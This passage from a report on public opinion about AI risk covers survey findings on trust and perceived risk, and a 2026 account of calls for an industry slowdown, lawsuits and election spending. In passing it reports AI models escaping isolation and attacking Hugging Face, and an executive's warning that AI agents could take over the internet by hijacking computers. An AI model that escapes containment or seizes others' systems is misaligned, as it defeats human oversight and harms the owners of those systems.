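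*The Effects of Epistemic Trust and Social Trust on Public Acceptance* describes risk researcher Lennart Sjöberg's argument that trust in institutions explains little of how risky people think a technology is. Research on a Swedish referendum about storing nuclear waste had shown that people could trust an industry's experts and still reject the project. Sjöberg thought they doubted the science itself, since even honest experts could have missed a danger. The same could be true of AI. OpenAI warns that new models behave in ways that are hard to predict, so a person could believe everything the company says and be more worried as a result.

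### The 2023 survey of American adults

In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) tested whether distrust of companies goes with concern about AI risk. They used a survey of 1,099 US adults from May to July 2023, which began around the time Sam Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license AI.

Bullock and colleagues asked people how far they agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction, and that it might harm them personally, people in the US, and future generations. They averaged the four answers into a score for perceived risk. To measure trust in AI companies, they asked whether people trusted the companies in general, to put safety before profit, and to control current and future AI.

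People who trusted the companies less saw more risk (correlation −0.39). This supports the first prediction, but trust accounts for only about 15% of the variation in perceived risk, so many people must have distrusted the companies without being very worried, or been worried without distrusting them.

Bullock and colleagues then looked at support for slowing AI development, through regulation or public campaigns, and support for banning some advanced AI, including AI smarter than humans and the data centres that could train it. They estimated how support changes with each factor when the other factors stay the same, along with age, sex, income, education, race, politics and exposure to AI. In the table, a coefficient of 0.49 for perceived risk means that when perceived risk is one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher, support is 0.49 standard deviations higher.

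| Factor | Slowing AI, without perceived risk in the model | Slowing AI, with it | Banning advanced AI, without it | Banning advanced AI, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.16 | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI itself | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | – | +0.49 | – | +0.59 |

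Perceived risk predicts support for slowing AI far more strongly than trust in the companies does. On the seven-point scale, a person whose perceived risk was one standard deviation higher would score about three-quarters of a point higher, while a person whose trust in the companies was one standard deviation lower would score only about a fifth of a point higher.

When the model accounts for perceived risk, the link between trust in companies and support for slowing AI shrinks by about half, and the link with support for banning AI disappears. Bullock and colleagues suggest that trust in companies may matter mostly because it affects how much risk people see. The figures fit that explanation, but they would look much the same if people first became worried about AI and then lost trust in the companies building it.

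In the model, trust in government goes with more support for slowing AI, yet Americans who said directly that they trusted the government were on the whole less keen to slow it down (a simple correlation of −0.28). People who trusted the government mostly trusted the companies and AI as well, and the positive link appears only when comparing people with the same level of trust in companies and the same level of trust in AI. Two of the three questions in the main measure of government trust also asked whether governments had the power to regulate AI, which is different from trusting them to do it well. With only the direct question, the coefficients for government trust fell to +0.08 for both policies.

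The questions about companies overlap with the questions about risk. Anyone who doubts that a company can control its future AI is already expressing concern about risk, so some of the correlation of −0.39 may come from asking nearly the same question twice. Bullock and colleagues also warn that the survey's focus on AI's risks may have influenced people's answers.

The biggest problem in testing the marketing prediction is that the risk score combines extinction with ordinary harm. On average, people rated extinction 3.9 out of 7, just below the midpoint, and harm to future generations 5.1. People who distrust the companies could be more worried than others about everyday harm but more dismissive of extinction, and the combined score would hide this. The data are public, so a researcher could check fairly quickly by analysing the extinction question alone.

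Lundgren and Tallberg found that trust in technology firms was only weakly related to support for regulation in the seven countries they studied.

### Optimism about science

A person's general attitude to technology could affect both their trust in companies and their concern about AI risk. Someone who thinks science makes the world better may like AI and also think well of the people who build it, even if neither opinion causes the other. The 2023 survey had no question about science in general, though its measure of trust in AI itself may partly reflect this attitude.

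The World Values Survey includes a question on science and technology, and in Flanders and Nungsari's analysis the answer to it predicted opinions of AI better than any other. Their full model used 287 survey questions. Given one person who thought AI was good for humanity and one who thought it was bad, it correctly identified which was which about 77% of the time, or about 75% without the science and technology question. The drop was small because many of the other answers carry similar information, but no other question was so consistently among the best predictors across the 24 national samples.

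The link between optimism about science and views of AI varied between groups of countries. In a group of ten mostly secular countries and territories, including the United States, Japan and Sweden, someone whose optimism about science was one standard deviation higher was about 14 percentage points more likely to think AI was good for humanity. In Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, there was no clear link. People there were less optimistic about science than people elsewhere, yet 66% of those with an opinion thought AI was good for humanity, the highest share of any group.

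Flanders and Nungsari found that confidence in social media and in other people went with a better opinion of AI, but some kinds of confidence in government and political leaders went with a worse one. They also sorted people into eleven groups by their values and social position, without using their views on AI. The group that liked AI most had rather low confidence in institutions, but within that group, people with more confidence in institutions liked AI better.

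Flanders and Nungsari suggest that some people may like AI because they expect capable institutions to manage it, while others hope it will replace people they distrust. If so, distrust of institutions could raise or lower a person's opinion of the technology, depending on what they imagine AI doing.

The analysis is weak evidence about concern over catastrophe, since a person can think AI is bad for humanity because it takes jobs or spreads lies. But it shows that a link between trust and opinion in one country may not hold in another, so the results of the 2023 survey, which covered only the United States, may not apply elsewhere.

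### Whether people dismiss the warnings

Distrust of AI leaders does not make most people dismiss warnings of catastrophe. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These shares add up to 147%, so at least 47% of Americans, or nearly two-thirds of those who distrusted AI leaders, must have been in both groups.

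The published figures don't show whether distrustful people were more concerned than trusting ones. Quinnipiac could settle that by publishing the answers about concern separately for each group.

A Politico poll from the same month covered the leaders' own warnings more directly. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that most Americans believed them. Since most Americans also distrust these leaders, many must believe a warning from people they don't trust. Such a warning can still be credible, because warning about its own product can cost a company business. People may also have heard the same warning from scientists outside the companies, or read about OpenAI's models escaping in July.

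Some people surely do think the warnings are marketing, but these polls don't show how many.

### When worry about AI lowers trust

Worry about AI can also come before distrust of companies. Someone might read about a model escaping its isolation and conclude that the company can't be trusted. In *Trust and Risk Perception*, a review of the research, Siegrist (2021) points out that surveys provide little evidence about which comes first, and calls for experiments to test whether trust shapes people's attitudes to a technology or results from them.

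The closest experiments on AI are about jobs and democracy. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,202 people in the UK and a repeat with 1,200 in the US. Some participants were shown a future in which AI replaces human workers, and others were shown one in which it creates jobs. The first group reported less trust in democracy and was less willing to get involved in political decisions about AI.

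The experiments randomly assigned each person to see a gloomy or a hopeful message about the future, so the message must have caused the difference. But some of that difference could come from the hopeful message raising trust rather than the gloomy one lowering it. The experiments also measured reactions to a single message, while real opinions form over years of news and experience.

Granulo and colleagues found a similar pattern in a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. People who thought AI destroyed more jobs than it created were less satisfied with democracy, after allowing for their politics and background. That view of jobs was the more common one in most of the countries, according to *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026), from Granulo's university, LMU Munich. The survey took place in April and May 2021 (Tognetti, *AI job fears linked to lower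 trust in democracy*, 2026). ChatGPT came out more than a year later, so few respondents could have been describing their own experience of a chatbot doing their work.

Nobody yet knows why the message has this effect. AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*, a release from Fuchs's university, says that the study did not examine the psychology behind it. People may blame politicians for failing to protect workers, or they may feel that companies have already made the important decisions.

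The experiments show that beliefs about AI can change how much people trust institutions, so worry could be causing at least some of the distrust in the 2023 survey. However, they dealt with job loss and trust in democracy, not human extinction and trust in OpenAI. Two further experiments could test whether worry causes distrust and whether distrust causes worry. In the first, a random half of the participants would read about a dangerous AI incident, and everyone would then rate their trust in the companies. In the second, a random half would read about dishonesty unrelated to safety, such as false accounting at an AI company, and everyone would then rate the risk of catastrophe.

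The effect on democracy could be a problem for supporters of binding rules. A worker who expects to lose her job to AI may want strict regulation but have less faith in the legislature that would have to pass it, and less interest in campaigning for it. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* that politicizing AI also reduces its potential to mobilize people.

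### Populist attitudes and AI

People with populist attitudes seem likely to distrust AI companies, since they already see politics as a struggle against a self-serving elite. But most research on their views of AI is about whether governments should use it.

*Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government* (König, 2022) surveyed a representative online panel in Germany about using AI to do routine work in public administration, to help politicians make decisions, and to make decisions in their place. Most people were sceptical, and populists appeared to oppose AI in political decisions. This fits their belief that ordinary people should decide, because an AI system would be another unelected authority.

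Like populists, people strongly committed to liberal democracy, which depends on open disagreement and the chance to challenge decisions, were less willing to let AI into high-level politics. Acceptance was higher among people who thought any method was fine if it gave people what they wanted but, perhaps surprisingly, not among those who wanted experts to govern. Opposition to AI in government is therefore a poor sign of populism, and an even poorer sign of fear of catastrophe, because a person can object to an AI minister without believing that AI could kill everyone. Pollsters could easily study the connection between populism and that fear by putting the standard statements about elites and a question about extinction in the same survey.

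Populist politicians may find support among people who expect AI to hurt workers. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians in November 2023. Participants watched a short video about ChatGPT and predicted what would happen when a company adopted such a tool, including to its profits, prices, product quality and staff. A statistical method then sorted them into four groups with similar answers:

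- 37.5% thought AI would replace workers and benefit only companies.
- 33.5% thought it would make workers better at their jobs and improve products.
- 17% mostly didn't know.
- 12% expected it to make little difference.

People in the group that expected AI to replace workers were more likely than the optimists in the second group to want AI taxed and regulated, and to want less immigration. The Americans among them were more likely than the optimists to have voted for Trump in 2020, while the Canadians were more likely to have voted for the left-wing New Democratic Party.

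Borwein and colleagues think a populist backlash like the earlier one against free trade is possible. But they measured beliefs about the economy, not hostility to elites. American politics has also changed since 2023. Democrats now trust AI companies less than Republicans do and support regulation more strongly, so a new survey might find these beliefs mainly on the left.

### People who reject AI's success

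Much of the public's concern has little to do with AI going wrong. In November 2026, the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 Americans about the futures that AI companies describe as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that majorities rejected them.

| Question in the Blue Rose poll | Share |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
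| View a future run by AI negatively | 67% |
| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

Only 20% welcomed a world without work. Teslo calls these answers a rejection of "AI gone right". She thinks people sense that they would lose the influence they now have through their jobs and their place in public institutions. This is plausible, but "a world without work" could also make people think of poverty or boredom, even though the companies usually promise that everyone would be well off. A pollster could test this by telling half the respondents that their income would stay the same.

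The answers also depend on which question is asked. At least 13% of the sample would press the button to stop AI from advancing but did not choose a world with no superintelligent agents. Some of them may want a pause, while others may be worried about something more ordinary, such as their jobs.

These results suggest that trust can sometimes make people more worried. Teslo describes a recent interview in which a member of Anthropic's safeguards team predicted that nearly everyone will become permanently unemployable. The more a listener trusts the company's honesty and competence, the more reason they have to fear for their job. Better safety tests wouldn't reassure them, because the prediction assumes that the technology works.

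Many Americans who fear physical harm from AI are thinking of people misusing it. When Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans also worry about AI models harming people by acting on their own. The two results are compatible because Quinnipiac asked only which worry was greater.

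### Where work, power and safety policy meet

Some safety policies would suit people who worry about jobs and power as well as those who fear catastrophe. Slower development would give workers more time to adapt and researchers more time to test AI systems. Human oversight appeals to the 68% who want people to make all major decisions, and could make it harder for an AI system to escape control. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Such a large majority must include many people whose main worry isn't extinction.

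Other policies serve only one of these concerns, such as tests that stop a model from helping with biological weapons, or retraining for translators who are losing clients. Public ownership could make the two concerns conflict. If the public owned half the stock of the AI companies, as most respondents in Verasight's June survey wanted, voters would get some of the profit from every release, including risky ones.

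Concern about jobs can also take politicians' time away from catastrophic risk. Europe Sun's *Reuters/Ipsos poll finds growing anxiety over AI adoption* reports that in June 2026, 53% of Americans worried that AI could put jobs in their own household at risk. A lost job is easy to picture, and the people affected can tell their representative about it, while nobody can yet describe living through an AI catastrophe.

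Borwein and colleagues' survey gives some idea of how people might choose, because participants could pick at most three of ten policies. Regulating AI and retraining workers were the most popular across the four groups. But the survey was about economic disruption, and "regulating AI" could mean anything from a safety test to a limit on layoffs. People who expected AI to replace workers also wanted less immigration, which shows how easily anger about AI can turn into support for unrelated policies.

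Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that news about extinction risk from AI distracts people from its present harms, but they did not test whether news about layoffs distracts people from extinction risk. Even if it doesn't, a politician could respond to voters' anger at AI companies with a tax on automation and money for retraining. That might satisfy many of those voters while still letting the companies decide for themselves how to test their most dangerous models.

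## What happened when company leaders asked for a slowdown in 2026

In September 2026 the leaders of four of the largest AI companies publicly called for slower AI development. Until then, most evidence on how people react when AI companies back strict rules had come from surveys about hypothetical or unnamed proposals. The September call was a real request from famous executives, and people had reason to expect very different results.

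If companies can lead on safety, rivals should have followed when one company set an example. If companies talk about safety out of self-interest, the request for a slowdown should have included something that benefited them. And if distrust reduces support for every measure that AI companies back, voters' support for regulation should have fallen once Sam Altman and Elon Musk were asking for it.

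### The July statement and Jacob Coxon's resignation

Employees asked for a slowdown before company leaders did. In July, more than 1,300 people at leading AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, attributes the letter to growing concern inside the companies.

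The letter's signatories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). Anthropic had made a similar argument in February, when it dropped its pledge to pause. The letter was awkward for people who want companies to lead, because many of those companies' employees thought the companies needed outside help to slow down.

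On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced on social media that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he thought neither company was acting responsibly. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would be as careful. Dario Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a race to the top, but Coxon saw the belief behind it as a reason the company couldn't stop.

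Anthropic researchers Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks both backed him. Marks, who leads a team that works on overseeing AI models, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He added that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

These warnings are hard to explain as marketing. Coxon gave up his job, and Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. A company doing that would not normally want its staff to tell investors that it has no plan for controlling its future products.

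### What Amodei asked for

Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. on Saturday 12 September. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote an hour later that "Dario is right", and Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay's direction was correct but the details needed work.

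*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing down. It says that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Amodei feared that this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

His other reason was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. It did little damage, but Amodei thought a more capable group of AI agents with similar aims could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the whole internet by hijacking other people's computers. He didn't treat the attack as a failure of OpenAI alone, because similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

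Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make each model safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they had. He was not calling for a halt to training. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of advanced AI. He argued that with current models to study, even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

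He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access much like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Leading companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress, with some help from governments.
- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

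Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, under which evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Within days, Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. This is good evidence that one company's promise can lead a rival to make the same one. But the access was voluntary, and Amodei wanted governments to make it compulsory.

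The second step is much harder to judge because it could make both the world safer and the companies richer. As an invented example, suppose two companies each spend $10 billion a year training bigger models just to keep their half of the market. If they agree to train half as much, each saves $5 billion and keeps the same share, while customers wait longer for better products. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant this as a reason companies could be careful, but a critic could quote the same words as proof of a cartel.

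For the third step, Amodei suggested starting with a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreements on testing before release would be harder to reach, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be hardest. He compared this limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. He argued that if democratic countries slowed down by more than their lead before China joined, Chinese projects would overtake them.

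### How much the request cost the companies

In an interview released the same day, Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. The delay is weaker evidence of a financial sacrifice for safety than his statement suggests, because Nolan had reported three days earlier that the sale had already slipped towards 2027, and OpenAI had begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

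Berkowitz suggests that the industry may also have asked for limits because it had no other way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms. Bernie Sanders had announced his bill to ban superintelligence nine days before the essay, and legislators were urging the Speaker of the House not to send members home without acting on AI. A company that expects regulation has good reason to ask for rules it can accept. That motive doesn't make the danger less real, and Amodei had called for regulation years before Sanders proposed a ban.

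Not everyone in the industry agreed. Hoffman (2026) wrote in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted no part in any arrangement resembling OPEC, the cartel of oil-producing countries. Both a cartel and a sincere safety agreement work badly if a large competitor stays outside, because that competitor can win the customers who are tired of waiting.

### Trump, Sacks and the accusation of a paid campaign

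David Sacks, Donald Trump's former adviser on AI, replied that Saturday night by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that they had only been seeking regulatory capture or running "an election-season psyop" (a psychological operation, or organised attempt to manipulate opinion).

A company that refuses the dare to slow down alone may be lying, or it may be sincere but expect its rivals to carry on, as the July letter explains. OpenAI did suspend some training eight days later, but only after another of its models had got past its isolation, so the suspension didn't show whether the company would slow down by choice.

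On Monday 14 September Trump wrote six posts on the subject. He called the fear that AI would take over the world a "hoax" and accused Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'", according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). He also called opponents of AI and data centres "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers". In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) reports that Trump grouped the warnings with climate change and the investigation into his links with Russia.

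Trump and Sacks disagreed about whether regulation would help the companies. Sacks thought they wanted it because it would, while Trump asked why they wanted rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Trump's question was reasonable, and one possible answer is that the executives believed their own warnings.

Sacks had also described those who warn about AI as a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of AI companies, examined where such attacks came from in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), published in the newsletter Model Republic. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts that were attacking AI safety advocates. He sorted the tweets into nine lines of attack, which included linking AI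 safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary.

All nine were long-standing, but Johnston found that each rose sharply just after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the AI industry or the White House, including those of Andreessen Horowitz, the podcast that Sacks co-hosts and the super PAC network Leading the Future. Johnston concluded that the critics themselves fitted the description they had given of a concerted campaign by people with money at stake.

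The analysis identifies the most vocal accounts, but it is weaker evidence that anyone was coordinating them. Johnston searched for accounts promoting these attacks, so his sample can't show how common such views were among other users. Everyone was also reacting to the same news, so people who shared an opinion may have posted at the same time without any plan. Some of the heaviest posters had no known link to the industry, and a few were on the left and dismissed safety fears as industry hype.

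Johnston also admits that "a large number of well-funded groups" are working to spread warnings about AI, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. Applying his method to accounts that praised Coxon would make the study much more informative. If those accounts had as many ties to donors and safety groups, the two campaigns would look alike, and readers would have to judge the arguments on their merits.

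### The antitrust lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies broke section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements among competitors to restrain trade. Competition keeps improving the products subscribers pay for, so the plaintiffs argue that an agreement to slow those improvements harms every customer. They want triple damages and a court order against the alleged coordination.

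The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They have no leaked emails or secret witnesses, and their complaint calls the agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one, and a day later its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had started working together some weeks earlier. The plaintiffs argue that the companies must have known the risk, since they asked for a waiver, and acted with intent, since they went ahead without one.

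None of the three replies set any limits, and praising an essay doesn't commit anyone to act on it. Lehane's statement is probably more useful to the plaintiffs. But companies that work together on safety might only be sharing ways to test models, which doesn't have to delay any product.

The plaintiffs accept the companies' warning about AI but deny that the companies have the right to decide together what to do about it. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if companies control safety through "private self-serving agreements". According to Huamani, the plaintiffs don't mind if each company slows down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

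That is close to the case for binding public rules, but four plaintiffs and their lawyers are poor evidence of what millions of subscribers think. Lawyers in a class action can also earn a great deal if they win. Still, a victory would change safety policy by making it much riskier for companies to agree on a slowdown among themselves. They would be left to slow down alone or wait for Congress.

Few people outside the companies supported an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which sounds broader than the narrow waiver Amodei described. By "moat-digging", the administration meant that the companies were trying to protect themselves from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in the Washington Monthly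 article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, though they want safety talks to go ahead under a different structure.

Antitrust specialists were less hostile to the companies, but most of those consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption. They welcomed guidance from regulators, which might, for example, let companies share a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons but forbid them to agree on release dates.

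In this case, a safety measure does seem to have suffered because companies asked for it. Critics mainly objected that the exemption would serve the companies, an objection they could hardly have made if university scientists had wanted permission to talk. However, such an exemption helps the companies whoever proposes it. A rule that only restricts them might not provoke the same suspicion.

### Public opinion before and after

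Public attention to AI risk rose sharply in September. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge that began with Coxon's post and grew when the executives spoke. Johnston cites Blue Rose Research polling in which AI's importance to the public rose more in one week than in the whole previous year. Navigator Research's surveys suggest that the rise lasted, since far more Americans put AI among their top issues in October than had the previous December.

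Support for regulation was slightly higher in Navigator's October survey, after AI executives had asked for regulation, than it had been the previous December. Most Republicans in the October survey wanted more regulation, a month after Trump had called the danger of AI a hoax. His posts may still have lowered Republican support, since a survey taken just before them might have found more Republicans in favour.

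There is less evidence on support for a slowdown. Half of the voters in the poll for Who Decides thought AI was moving too fast, and in October the Associated Press and NORC found that 64% of Americans thought so. The two polls had different samples and sponsors, so the gap may not reflect a change of opinion.

The calls for a slowdown don't seem to have made the executives popular, since most Americans in Quinnipiac's September poll distrusted them. Quinnipiac had not published the same question before the calls, so it is unclear whether trust rose or fell. Pew could find out by repeating its February question on confidence in AI companies.

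The larger difficulty is isolating the effect of the executives' backing, because Coxon's post, OpenAI's escaped models and the election campaign all pushed AI into the news in the same few weeks. That would require a comparison with the same demand for a slowdown, made at the same time without any company behind it, and no such case exists.

Earlier campaigns are imperfect comparisons for judging how much Amodei's authorship affected voters' views of his proposal. The March 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause when AI was far less capable. Sanders's bill came nine days before Amodei's essay and had no support from the leading companies, but he wanted a permanent ban, and many Republicans dislike him. If voters preferred Amodei's proposal to Sanders's, the reason could be its content or its lack of a party label rather than its author.

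A pollster who interviewed people every day that month could estimate the executives' effect somewhat better. Coxon posted on a Tuesday, the executives spoke on Saturday and Trump replied on Monday. A change in answers between Friday and Sunday would be some evidence of that effect, although many people would not yet have heard the news, and two days of interviews would produce a small sample.

The episode is therefore reasonable evidence that company leaders can ask for regulation without destroying public support for it. It doesn't show that they helped, because support might have risen further if Americans had heard the warning only from Coxon and from scientists with no ties to the industry.

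Industry backing may matter more to politicians than to voters. It let Sacks and the Trump administration argue that regulation was a trick by large companies. But the administration had long opposed AI regulation, so the companies' support may not have changed its position.

### Money and votes in the November elections

AI companies and their investors funded both sides of the 2026 campaign over AI regulation, so voters who distrusted AI companies could not always avoid helping one of them. Leading the Future got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors. Its main opponent was Public First, a network that supports stronger safety rules. Anthropic gave $40 million to a pro-safety political group.

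Sledge (2026) tracked this spending for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. The table gives his figures from federal election filings, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

| Money in the 2026 elections | $ million |
|---|---|
| Spent by both networks in the primaries | 50.7 |
| Part of that spent for or against Alex Bores | 21.3 |
| Spent by Leading the Future on the general election by 26 October | 7.4 |
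| Leading the Future's remaining cash | 34 |

The networks therefore spent about 42% of their primary money on one candidate for a Manhattan seat. Bores lost, but he told The Intercept that the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Fortune reported a higher total for the race, about $27 million, which probably includes groups outside these two networks.

Voters may not be able to tell from filings whether an AI company funded an advertisement. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

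The advertisements often showed little sign of their connection to AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), published by the investigative news site Bellingcat, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One praised a Democrat in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, while another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". This is only weak evidence that the groups doubted voters would like their views on AI, because political groups of every kind campaign on whichever issues they think will help them win.

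Leading the Future's spending also bears on whether the September calls were sincere. Altman said he would welcome a federal safety framework, but the super PAC, which has ties to OpenAI's president, had spent millions of dollars against a co-author of New York's safety law. Altman's statement and the spending are compatible if OpenAI wants one federal standard to replace stricter state laws. The spending is better evidence of self-interest than anything in Amodei's essay, although it concerns a different company, and OpenAI's president is free to spend his own money as he likes.

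According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs had backed lost in November, as did the super PACs' biggest general election bet, in South Carolina. Public First, which had an obvious interest in seeing the results that way, called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

The results are weak evidence that AI money backfired, because Democrats did well across the country. Suppose an AI super PAC backed ten Republicans in close races and seven lost (these figures are invented). If 70% of Republicans in similar races without AI money also lost, the money made no difference. If 90% lost, it may have helped. A fair comparison would match each candidate with one from the same party in a similar district who had no AI money, and would need more cases than this election offers.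 According to The Intercept, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October.

A super PAC that backs candidates who are almost certain to win can claim a high success rate without changing any results. Its real aim may be to earn the gratitude of members of Congress, which election results don't measure.

Local votes on data centres were much clearer. Voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41, and they were deciding on the buildings themselves rather than on a candidate with views on many subjects. A Democratic wave could not easily explain such a lopsided result, but concerns about electricity bills and water could. The votes show that opposition to the industry can win elections, but they do not establish that voters were thinking about catastrophic risk.

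### The argument over handing decisions to AI

After the election season, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which set out principles for legislation and listed steps Anthropic was taking voluntarily. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing itself. They are more demanding than the draft bill Anthropic had been circulating in October, at least as critics described it. Legislators will learn more about the company's intentions from how it responds to a bill with a speed limit than from these principles.

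By then AI leaders were arguing in public about whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. On 25 November Axios reported, in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would do so and in many cases should. The article also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic.

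Anthropic answered that it trains its models not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its report.

Altman had agreed with Amodei about pacing only ten weeks earlier, so the companies' agreement on safety was limited. Their rivalry could be useful if it pushes each of them to promise more human control. It could also produce only talk, because an executive can speak up for humanity without changing a product. Most Americans in Blue Rose's November poll wanted humans to make all major decisions, so supporting human control was a popular position for a competitor to take.

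The dispute may particularly harm Anthropic, since the company asks people to trust it more than its rivals on safety. Someone who believed Amodei's warnings in September could conclude in November that his company was careful about accidents but too relaxed about who would govern afterwards. An evaluator could not settle that worry by checking whether Anthropic runs its tests.

Amodei distinguished between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Most people would probably accept that distinction, but many important decisions involve both. An AI system that decides who gets a loan, or whether the next model is safe enough to release, completes a task and also exercises power over people.

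## What public participation has changed

For now, humans decide how to train and test AI models, but most of these decision-makers work for AI companies. Supporters of direct participation want ordinary citizens to share in making those decisions. Since 2023, companies, governments and nonprofits have consulted thousands of people about how AI should behave and who should control it.

Public participation exercises can fail because the organisers ignore what participants tell them. They can also fail when the organisers follow the advice, if people who didn't take part still see the result as somebody else's decision.

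### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project let about 1,000 Americans write the principles for an AI model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes how the researchers turned participants' votes into training material.

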